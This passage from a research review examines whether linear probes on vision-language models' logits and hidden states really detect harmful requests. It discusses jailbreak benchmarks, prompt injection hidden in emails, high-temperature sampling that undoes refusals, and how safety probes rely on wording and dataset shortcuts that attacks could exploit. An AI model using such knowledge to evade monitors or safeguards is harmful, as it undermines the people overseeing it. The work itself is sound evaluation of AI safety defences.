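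A fine-tuned version of MiniGPT-v2 is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers placed its point of separation at layer 12 and used layer 6 as the nearest safety layer, so the gap was six layers instead of two. If such gaps made models unsafe, this version should have been less safe, but its attack success rate fell from 98.93% to 49.82% on MM-SafetyBench and from 93.44% to 7.17% on VLGuard. The fine-tuning evidently improved safety in some other way.

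Self-Aware Safety Augmentation (SASA), the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, doesn't settle the matter either. It supplies an earlier layer with information from a later one. If H₁₃ and H₁₅ are the hidden states of LLaVA's layers 13 and 15 at one token, SASA replaces H₁₃ with

(⟨H₁₃, H₁₅⟩ / ⟨H₁₅, H₁₅⟩) H₁₅

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The fraction is a single number, so the new state is simply a rescaled copy of H₁₅. With this change, LLaVA's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 97.86% to 0.64%. However, SASA also trains a linear probe on the output logits and refuses any request that the probe flags. A better test of late recognition would be to make the same change without the probe and see whether LLaVA itself refused more often.

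### Equal refusals and different hidden states

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse equally often have similar hidden states, as they should if hidden states determined behaviour in a simple way. They used text-only Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained another copy on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Both copies ended with attack success rates close to zero.

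The researchers then read the hidden states while the models were writing their answers. DangerLens converts a middle-layer state to the last layer's format, using a matrix that represents how changes at that layer affect the last one, and then passes the result through the output layer. The logit lens skips this conversion and treats the state as if it were in the last layer's format. At each layer, DangerLens keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A language model that was not told which copy a token came from judged whether it was relevant to the request and whether it named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. It put words about recognising danger or staying safe into separate categories.

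At all three sizes, the copy with the harmful past had more dangerous words in its lists on average. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. In that model, the difference was close to zero at the first layer and peaked at 0.255 near the middle. In the other two models, it peaked closer to the output.

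The ordinary logit lens would have missed much of this. In a comparison using one training run per model size, the gap for the smallest, middle and largest models was 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100 words with DangerLens, but −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035 words with the logit lens. Small or absent signals in other studies that use the logit lens may therefore be partly due to the lens itself.

Yang and colleagues also gave both copies the same further training on harmful answers. The attack success rate rose faster at first in the copies that had already been trained on such answers. In one example, the middle layers of the 4-billion-parameter model favoured "phishing" while the model was refusing a request. After 200 harmful training examples, the word appeared in an unsafe answer to the same request.

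The two copies refused equally often, so their refusal rates did not reveal these differences. The extra dangerous words did not necessarily make the model easier to retrain, since the earlier harmful training could have caused both. A dangerous word in a hidden state also does not show that the model has classed the request as dangerous, because a model needs the concept of phishing to understand a question about it. The result shows that dangerous content can be present in a hidden state even when the model refuses, so its presence does not by itself explain why a model complies.

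Sampling shows more simply that the same internal information can lead to different behaviour. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* took text prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts had at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. All ten answers to a prompt start from the same hidden states and first-token logits, so the model registered the same thing about the request each time.

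For some requests, a few random choices at the start were enough to replace a refusal with another kind of reply, although a temperature of 2 is high and a reply that is not a refusal may still be harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of the sampled answers departed from the usual refusal opening within four tokens, but about half of these still used the wording of a known refusal or declined in other words.

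### After the first token

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the logits for the second and later tokens of LLaVA's answer. The probes' performance declined gradually at later tokens on all three main tasks. The researchers suggest that the model has the most information when it begins to respond, and that it then "fools itself" as it continues.

The hidden states for the picture and the question stay the same however long the answer becomes, and the model can use them to compute every new token. But the logits for a later token mainly reflect which word fits next. A probe may do worse on them because that word depends more on grammar and on the answer so far, even if the information about the request is still available.

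At the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, the probe's performance recovered to about its first-token level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine the question and the answer to determine whether the response is complete. By then, the sequence also contains the whole answer, so the probe could be detecting harmful text that the model has just written. The recovery is therefore consistent with information about the request persisting throughout the answer, but doesn't prove that it did. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a similar recovery in text models when the researchers inserted the markers of a new assistant turn partway through an answer.

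Information from the picture may be especially likely to lose influence. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied why vision-language models describe things that are not in an image. Tokens that matched the image gradually became less favoured as the answer went on, though they still ranked fairly high even when the model produced a different one. Meaningful tokens were favoured most strongly before the final layer. Reinforcing the visual information and using the earlier layers reduced descriptions of absent things by about 40% on average in open-ended answers.

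This finding concerns accuracy and extends only partly to disguised requests. In MM-SafetyBench, the dangerous phrase is often only in the image, so a model that stopped using the image might also stop registering the danger. But the phrase identifies the activity, so if the model gives detailed instructions for that activity, the image must still be influencing the answer.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which suggests another way that information about danger could lose its effect. If training connected this information only to the opening words, it could remain in the model's hidden states throughout the answer without affecting the words that follow.

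### Weighing the explanations

Loss during generation can help explain why the model continues with an answer, but not why its first word isn't a refusal, because the model computes the first-token logits before it writes anything. LLaVA's first word is often a neutral word such as "The", which leaves room for a refusal later in the sentence, but by then both the training and the text so far make an answer more likely.

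The probes succeed at the output layer, so the information they detect is present before the model's first word. Late recognition can therefore explain an unsafe answer only if the information arrives too late for a mechanism in the earlier layers. The five heads that Wang and colleagues disabled could be part of such a mechanism. But their experiment covered only refused requests, and fine-tuning made MiniGPT-v2 safer even though the gap between its layers grew. The late peak in HiddenDetect could equally come from a refusal that forms slowly or never becomes strong enough to prevent an answer.

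A weak link between registering harm and refusing fits the widest range of results. LLaVA's image training had no category of refusals, so the model had little chance to learn to refuse when a picture shows the danger. In the text models that Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied, strengthening the harm direction produced refusals, most reliably in Llama-3. This suggests that the link exists but that an ordinary request may not activate it strongly enough. A direct test would strengthen the same direction in a vision-language model on disguised requests that it normally answers, see whether it refuses, and check that it still answers harmless requests with similar pictures.

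The two newer models may also have answered some requests because they barely registered them as unsafe. The harm detector in the same study missed many of the requests that these models answered.

Many of the attacks in the 2024 study asked for professional advice or concerned politics. LLaVA may never have learned to decline such requests, so there may never have been a link between registering them as unsafe and refusing them.

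## Whether the probe reads the model or the test data

Explaining why a model answers a request that it registers as unsafe is worthwhile only if the model does register the danger. For LLaVA, the main evidence is the success of the probe, and getting from there to recognition takes four steps:

1. The probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones, including requests that were not in its training data.
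2. The first-token logits therefore contain a difference between the two groups.
3. That difference is harm.
4. The model therefore recognises harm.

The probe receives only the logits, so if it succeeds on new requests, the logits must contain some difference. The last two steps need more support.

### Why success on the training data shows nothing

Zhao and colleagues fitted their probe to 1,220 examples. A probe on the logits is equivalent to one on the last hidden state, so it had in effect 4,096 weights to adjust. If yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and −1 for a safe one, the probe fits the training data perfectly when

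wᵀhᵢ = yᵢ for every i from 1 to 1,220

These are 1,220 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any set of labels. If the hidden states are the rows of a matrix H and the labels form a list y, one solution is

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

The second section's example had two hidden states, (2, 0) for the safe request and (2, 1) for the unsafe one. The weights (−0.5, 2) give them scores of −1 and 1, as required. The weights (0.5, −2) fit just as well if the labels are swapped.

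A probe could therefore separate the training data perfectly even if coin tosses had decided the labels, but it would be right on only about half of new requests. LLaVA's probe was right on 90.09% of the 3,260 test requests, so memorising the training labels cannot explain its accuracy.

Researchers can check this directly by shuffling the labels and training the probe again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so for models trained on simple sequence tasks. On one task with two equally common answers, probes trained on the correct labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the average accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels was always between 49.8% and 50.2%.

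Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding check for probes that detect grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. New sentences contain many of the same words, so a probe that merely memorises words can do well on the control task even with held-out data. The measure of interest is

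selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A safety probe can be highly selective without detecting whether requests are unsafe. If most of the unsafe requests had dark pictures, a probe that only detected dark pictures would be highly selective, because random labels break every link between the labels and the requests, including any link with brightness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on models' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, which goes too far for a safety probe.

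Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe was right 74.48% of the time on random word tags, only about 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the hidden states may themselves contain enough information to recover the random tags, in which case the control score does not measure the probe's ability to memorise.

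### A classifier that never uses LLaVA

A more useful check for the 2024 study is to leave out the model being probed. Zhao and colleagues did this by training linear classifiers on CLIP's output, using the same training and test requests. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, so they could test the picture and text of a request separately.

| Classifier's input | Attack success rate | Accuracy | AUC |
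|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, picture only | 15.84% | 76.78% | 0.857 |
| CLIP, text only | 6.35% | 89.82% | 0.958 |
| CLIP, picture and text | 8.30% | 87.06% | 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits | 7.00% | 90.09% | 0.970 |

The text-only classifier and the LLaVA probe differ in accuracy by only nine of the 3,260 test requests. The text-only classifier also missed slightly fewer attacks. Adding the picture made this classifier a little worse, perhaps because the extra inputs gave it more ways to overfit a small training set.

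The text alone should not have been enough to identify the attacks, because MM-SafetyBench moves the dangerous phrase from the question into the picture. But Zhao and colleagues looked through the data and found that the attacks often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace", "nearly impossible to detect" and "discreetly", which the normal prompts did not. The rewriting had removed the name of the activity but left the tone of the question. The pictures in the attacks also showed illegal or harmful text and activities, and were usually darker and gloomier than those in the normal prompts.

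Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the hidden knowledge in the logits comes from CLIP. That is plausible for the pictures, since LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. But LLaVA processes the question with Vicuna, not CLIP's text encoder, so the text-only result needs another explanation. Most likely, the questions in the two groups are worded differently, and both CLIP and Vicuna preserve this difference.

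The baseline does not prove that the LLaVA probe relies on such phrases. A model that judged harm would also take them into account, because someone who wants to do something without leaving a trace may well have bad intentions. A dark picture is much weaker evidence of bad intentions. But the test data cannot distinguish a model that judges harm from one that merely preserves the wording, so the probe's AUC of 0.970 gives little reason to prefer either account.

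The study's test on deceptive questions is stronger evidence that LLaVA contributes something. The picture-only classifier had an AUC of 0.498, about chance, because ordinary and deceptive questions used similar pictures. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.921 and an accuracy of 84.78%, so the wording was again a strong clue. But the LLaVA probe's accuracy was 92.44%, which is 7.7 percentage points higher than the text-only classifier's, compared with a lead of 0.3 points on the attacks. Some of that lead could come from comparing the question with the picture, although Vicuna may also be better than CLIP at representing language.

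### What happens on new datasets

The 2024 study drew its training and test attacks from the same benchmark, so a giveaway phrase in one set was likely to appear in the other. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the team that developed SASA) tested what happens when the data change. It used text-only prompts on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Its probes used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The output layer turns that state into the first-token logits, so the findings bear directly on logit probes.

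Each probe was trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. When the test requests came from the same two collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%. The same probes were then tested on three collections not used in training. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain harmful requests, and the third, Dolly, contains ordinary ones. The probes classified between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench requests as harmful, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench requests. The following four cases cover most of that range.

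| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones. These probes had learned something nearly unrelated to harm outside their training data. A badly placed threshold could account for some of the missed requests, since scores may be lower overall on a new dataset. But moving the threshold would not normally reverse the order of the two shares, because it raises or lowers them together.

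Wang, Wei and colleagues next asked how much of the success on familiar data required a language model. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, on the same collections. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased some of them, changing the phrasing but keeping the harmless meaning. The probes had labelled 20.6% to 36.5% of these requests harmless before the paraphrasing, and labelled 82.7% to 100% harmless afterwards. Their labels therefore depended much more on how a request was phrased than on whether it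 named something dangerous.

The rewriting has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe may treat such odd text as unlike its harmless examples. The paraphrases may have succeeded partly because they resembled Alpaca, the harmless training set in that experiment, which is also machine-written. These problems make it harder to tell which feature the probes used, but none of them suggests that it was harm.

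Individual words also affected the probes' results. On the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The choice of layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, probes were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on familiar data. On AdvBench they were 23.3% to 32.5% accurate, compared with 31.7% to 46.0% at the middle layer. The results were also similar for base models and versions trained to follow instructions, so the probes can't have been relying mainly on a refusal learned in safety training.

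### Whether broader training data help

An obvious reply is that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained their probes on too little data. Each probe was trained on at most 500 harmful requests from one source and at most 500 harmless requests from another. A probe can separate two such sources by their style without learning anything about harm. A poor result therefore shows that this training failed to find a general signal, but the model may still have one.

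Testing a probe on more examples from a single source doesn't show whether it reads the model or the test data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained classifiers on the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B using three much larger datasets, one of which supplied about 100,000 prompts. The F1 scores were 99.1%, 82.7% and 83.5%, but the paper tested each classifier on the dataset it was trained on and did not compare it with a classifier that used only the text. The paper concludes that the hidden states contain safety information in "linearly separable form". But the classifier was a six-layer network, which can separate groups that no weighted sum can, so its scores don't show that the information is linearly separable.

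Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a benchmark of 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and attacks hidden in emails. He trained linear probes on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For comparison, he also pooled the datasets and split them at random into training and test sets, as most studies do.

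| Model | AUC, random division | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Broader data helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench without having trained on it, and it labelled 99.6% of Dolly harmless. An AUC of 0.912 on an unseen dataset is much better than the near-total failure in *False Sense of Security*. But the probe still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, a weakness the random division would not have revealed.

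Fomin also showed how a random division could inflate the scores. A separate classifier trained on the same hidden states correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these reveals the label. Yet the scores also fell on datasets that contain both kinds, and seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise failed to close the gap. One method removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. This lowered the probe's accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that help to detect attacks.

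On some datasets, the results depended on which token the probe read. Fomin's main probes used the last token of the user's message, where the probe caught 43% of HarmBench and 71% of a collection of attacks hidden in emails. At the last marker before the answer, where the model computes its first-token logits, it caught 65% of HarmBench but only 29% of the email attacks. One would expect this if the last marker mainly encodes refusal, since models often refuse openly harmful requests but may not treat an instruction in an email as something to refuse.

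The prompt can also affect how well a probe performs on unfamiliar datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and placed the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average AUC on unfamiliar datasets by 3.8 percentage points when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were "A" and "B". Adding an unrelated sentence instead had almost no effect. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on naming harm, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness.

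The problem seems to extend beyond academic benchmarks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes took little compute to run, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

### Matched pairs

Another way to improve a probe is to train it on data where the shortcuts don't work. XSTest suits this because its safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest using four base models and tested them only on types of question absent from the training data.

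The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931, so the hidden states contained useful information that the word and character counts did not. Probes can therefore do more than count words when the training data require it. The result doesn't show that the same information reaches the first-token logits, because Tsatsos mostly used layers in the middle or later part of the models and averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

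The probes lost much of their advantage on OR-Bench, an independent collection that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Their AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test that used only those as safe examples would have found almost no false alarms.

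Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used much closer matching. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Standard tests compare the moment when the agent has just read the attack with other moments in the same conversation. They found that a classifier could pass such a test without using the model. It reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 using seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the length of the text.

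The researchers therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without it, and with a version that put a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. After the researchers added similar examples to the training data and changed the fitting method, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. The new fitting method alone lowered them only to 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

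The signal used by the better-trained probes did not work equally well everywhere. In applications absent from the training data, these probes rarely raised false alarms but caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probes caught 95%.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) found an even clearer failure in an agent that takes both text and images. Four numbers, including the step in the task and the length of the prompt, perfectly separated attacked from clean steps for two kinds of text attack. The researchers then replaced each attack with harmless text in the same place. The probe had evidently learned to detect extra text, because its AUC for telling attacks from the harmless text was about 0.36 for both kinds of attack, meaning it usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

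### Questions that are harmful only with the picture

The same approach could fix the wording problem in MM-SafetyBench. A matched pair would use the same question, such as how to make "this product", once with a picture of a bomb and once with a picture of a lamp in the same style. A text-only classifier would give both requests the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. But a picture-only classifier could still separate them by detecting the bomb, so the test would not show whether the model had connected the picture with the question.

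Testing whether the probe reads the model or the test data requires examples whose danger depends on both the text and the picture. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced MSSBench, a benchmark in which the same kind of request can be safe or unsafe depending on the situation in the picture. Half of its 1,960 request-picture pairs show a safe situation and half show an unsafe one. *MCBench* (2026) extends this to cases where the answer depends on an image, a sound recording and something a person says.

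*VLSBench* (2024) calls the flaw that such benchmarks are designed to avoid "visual safety information leakage", meaning that the text repeats what is dangerous about the picture. To measure it, the researchers used a safety model to classify each request, then counted how many of the unsafe requests were also harmful with the text alone. This method finds explicit repetition but could miss the leakage in MM-SafetyBench. Training a text-only classifier is a stricter test, because a safety model may classify a question containing the word "discreetly" as safe, while a classifier trained on the dataset learns that the word occurs only in attacks.

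*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tries to prevent leakage when the data are written. Its instructions to the question-writing model include a "text-only reader test", which requires that a person who saw the question without the picture would find it innocent. The test rules out words such as "undetected" and "sabotage", and it would also exclude several of the phrases that Zhao and colleagues found. One approved example sounds like a question about making a fresh start and becomes a question about self-harm only with a picture of a rooftop.

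If a harmless question appears only with dangerous pictures, a probe can infer the label from the question alone. A simple design avoids this by using every question and every picture equally often in safe and unsafe requests. In this illustration, the snack contains no milk and the milkshake contains no peanuts.

| Question | Picture of a peanut snack | Picture of a milkshake |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I give this to my son, who is allergic to peanuts?" | Unsafe | Safe |
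| "Can I give this to my son, who is allergic to milk?" | Safe | Unsafe |

A text-only or picture-only classifier has an AUC of 0.5 here. A linear classifier that receives separate text and picture embeddings, like the combined CLIP baseline, also fails. Its score is the sum of one number for the question, a, and another for the picture, b. The two unsafe requests have a total score of

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

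and the two safe ones have a total of

(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

These totals are equal, so the classifier can't put both unsafe requests above a threshold and both safe ones below it. A linear probe on the logits could separate them, but only if the model had already combined the picture with the question. If the probe succeeded, that would rule out the explanation that the logits only contain information supplied by CLIP or the wording.

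In this test, the probe might detect a match between the picture and the question rather than harm, because in both unsafe requests the picture contains the food that the question names. To distinguish the two, the test would also need harmless matches, such as a picture of a peanut snack with a question about a son who loves peanuts.

Researchers can also hold one part of the request constant. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs every picture in one dataset with the same neutral question, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the picture. Another of its datasets combines eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image and random noise, with three types of question, so researchers can measure how much of an effect comes from a picture's content and how much from having a picture at all.

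Few safety probes have had to pass such tests. According to *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), earlier studies commonly report a probe's accuracy without showing that the probe relies on the context of a request rather than on simpler properties of the image.

### From readable to recognised

Even if a probe passed all these tests and the difference in the logits really reflected harm, that would not show that the model recognises harm. A classifier trained on a camera's pixel values can tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but the camera does not recognise cats. It only records the information that the classifier uses to tell them apart.

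Unlike a camera, a language model transforms its input heavily. If a simple probe succeeds at a late layer on requests where a simple classifier fails on the input, as in the allergy example, the model must have computed some of what the probe detects. The comparison with the input is essential. In *False Sense of Security*, probes did well on familiar data even at the first layer, so their success at the last layer was no evidence that the model had computed what they detected.

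Recognition also suggests that the information affects what the model does. To test this, researchers have to change the signal and observe the model's behaviour. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues strengthened the harm direction in text models, the models refused harmless requests and described them as harmful. This is better evidence of recognition than a probe's accuracy, because training a probe doesn't change the model's replies.

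Removing a signal gives results that are harder to interpret. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers that are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If a probe uses only the first number, deleting it would make that probe useless. But the model could still use the second number and behave as before, and a new probe would succeed again. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its full title, which states that removing a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test". Similarly, when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the probe's AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated.

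The conclusions also depend on what researchers remove. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that projects a model's text and image representations onto directions associated with safety. Without the image projection, the success rate of one image-based attack rose from 4.60% to 46.13% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 14.78% to 45.71% on LLaVA-OneVision. The image projection is therefore important to the defence. But the researchers had added this step themselves, so removing it does not show that the original models used the same directions to judge safety.

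The most direct approach is to ask the model whether a request is safe. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this with three of their models, which were right between 96.5% and 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the probes had failed. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that a model cannot recognise harm. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, the probe succeeded but the model's answers to the direct question were worse than chance.

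The models' good answers could also have a shallow cause. The four collections in that test contained either openly harmful requests or ordinary instructions, which a classifier that only counts words could probably have separated just as well. A harder test would ask the models the direct question about the rewritten requests and XSTest's safe questions, which misled the probes. Correct answers there would show that the models can distinguish harm from the words that usually accompany it.

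## How far the findings carry to other data, models and inputs

Researchers can train a new probe on labelled examples from a new model or kind of request, or apply an existing probe unchanged. If a new probe succeeds, the logits also differ between safe and unsafe requests in the new setting, though the difference may be unrelated to the original one. Transfer, where the existing probe succeeds unchanged, shows that a difference it learned to use is present in both settings. Transfer is harder to achieve, but it is more useful because nobody has labelled examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

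For nearly all the evidence in their 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, task and form of prompt. The similar results for the three forms of prompt therefore don't show that one probe would work with all of them.

### Moving a probe between models

Logits look more portable than hidden states. Two models with the same vocabulary produce the same number of logits, in the same token order, even if their hidden states differ in size. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 share a vocabulary, so a probe trained on the logits of one could take the logits of the other as input.

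The scores could still be meaningless. In the four-token model from the second section, a probe with a weight of 1 on "Sorry" gave the same scores as one with weights of 2 on "I" and −1 on "Sure". Another model could have the same four tokens but a different output layer that gives "I" the same logit for both requests.

| Token | Model A, safe | Model A, unsafe | Model B, safe | Model B, unsafe |
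|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sorry | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On model A, both probes give the safe request a score of 0 and the unsafe one a score of 2. On model B, the probe that uses "Sorry" still gives 0 and 2, but the other gives 2 to both requests, so it can't separate them. No amount of data from model A could show which probe would transfer. In a real model, thousands of independent changes to a probe would leave its scores on that model the same, but any of them could affect its scores on another model. Zhao and colleagues did not report testing a probe on any model other than the one it was trained on.

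### Larger models and a different architecture

A supplement to the 2024 study covers LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, in versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. It reports only how far each probe's AUC exceeded that of the model's own readout, not the AUCs themselves. The readout is most likely the probability of "No" in reply to a direct question, because the LLaVA-1.5-7B figures in the same comparison match that model's results on the direct question.

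| LLaVA-NeXT version | Gain in AUC, unanswerable questions | Gain in AUC, unsafe requests | Gain in AUC, deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.224 | 0.398 | 0.055 |
| 13B | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.113 |
| 34B | 0.383 | 0.628 | 0.284 |

The probe beat the readout in all nine cases, so the gap between them persists in a model nearly five times as large as LLaVA-1.5-7B. These figures don't show that the logits of larger models hold more information about danger, because a large gain can also come from a bad readout. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a gain of 0.628 means that the 34B model's own readout had an AUC of at most 0.372 on unsafe requests and usually ranked safe and unsafe requests the wrong way round. Reversing that ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.628 and reduced the probe's lead to at most 0.372.

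The supplement also tests Cobra, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters whose language model is a state space model, not a transformer. A transformer's attention heads take information directly from earlier positions in the sequence, while a state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. If the probes depended on attention, they should fail on Cobra. The table below compares the probes with Cobra's own readout and with the best classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on CLIP's output for the same tasks.

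| Task | AUC, Cobra's own readout | AUC, probe on Cobra | AUC, best CLIP classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 0.547 | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| Unsafe requests | 0.573 | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Deceptive questions | 0.438 | 0.929 | 0.921 |

The probes work on Cobra, which is not a transformer, so the method does not require one. But they do only about as well as CLIP classifiers, which use no language model, and slightly worse on unsafe requests. Cobra's logits evidently preserve the differences in wording and pictures that the CLIP classifiers use, and there is little sign that Cobra adds any information of its own.

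Methods that rely less on labels did poorly on Cobra, as they had on LLaVA. On unsafe requests, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues had an AUC of 0.621 and representation engineering had 0.640. Inference-time intervention had nearly matched the logit probe on LLaVA, but it works only on transformers, so it could not be used on Cobra.

Some text-only evidence also suggests that jailbreaks can be distinguished from harmless prompts across model architectures. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt in eight models, including the state space model Mamba2, and report consistent differences in the models' internal states. They used attention outputs and hidden states from every layer instead of first-token logits. They also caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak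 to succeed.

### One probe for six collections

The 2024 study took all its attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Wang and colleagues used a wider range of data to train an ordinary first-token probe, which they compared with their own method, SASA. For each of three models, they fitted one probe to about 330 examples, including 130 attacks from MM-SafetyBench, 40 examples from VLGuard, 10 from FigStep, and 50 questions from each of three ordinary collections. The probe's accuracy on the remaining examples varied widely.

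| Test data | Correct label | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Unsafe | 97.46% | 98.68% | 99.81% |
| FigStep | Unsafe | 95.00% | 100% | 100% |
| VLGuard | Unsafe | 59.19% | 86.76% | 82.11% |
| MM-Vet | Safe | 87.50% | 69.72% | 77.98% |
| COCO-VQA | Safe | 100% | 100% | 99.60% |
| ScienceQA | Safe | 100% | 99.11% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues list VLGuard with the two collections of attacks, so the VLGuard figures probably cover only harmful requests. If so, the probe on LLaVA missed about four in ten of those requests, although its training data included examples from the same source.

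The uniform format of the other attacks may explain the contrast. In the FigStep example that Wang and colleagues print, the text asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list, and only the image names the topic. If other FigStep requests use the same text, ten examples are enough for a probe to learn it. MM-SafetyBench also has a recognisable format, a typed phrase under a picture, which the ordinary collections do not share. In VLGuard, the danger can come from either the picture or the text, so a probe is less likely to find a single feature that identifies unsafe requests.

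An experiment that varied the number of training examples fits this explanation, though it used the full SASA method. On MiniGPT-v2, halving the examples raised the attack success rate from 9.91% to 25.96% on VLGuard, but only from 1.29% to 1.93% on MM-SafetyBench.

The rate of false alarms also varied by dataset. The plain probes flagged almost none of the safe questions in COCO-VQA and ScienceQA, but between 12.5% and 30.3% of those in MM-Vet. MM-Vet includes pictures of text, such as an equation to solve, which a probe might flag if it has learned to associate typed words with attacks.

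### Safe and unsafe requests with a similar structure

Wang and colleagues also tested the plain probe on safe and unsafe requests with a similar structure. One set combines the MM-SafetyBench attacks with the safe requests that Zhao and colleagues made to match them. The other uses VLGuard's safe and unsafe examples. Each probe was trained on only ten examples per scenario.

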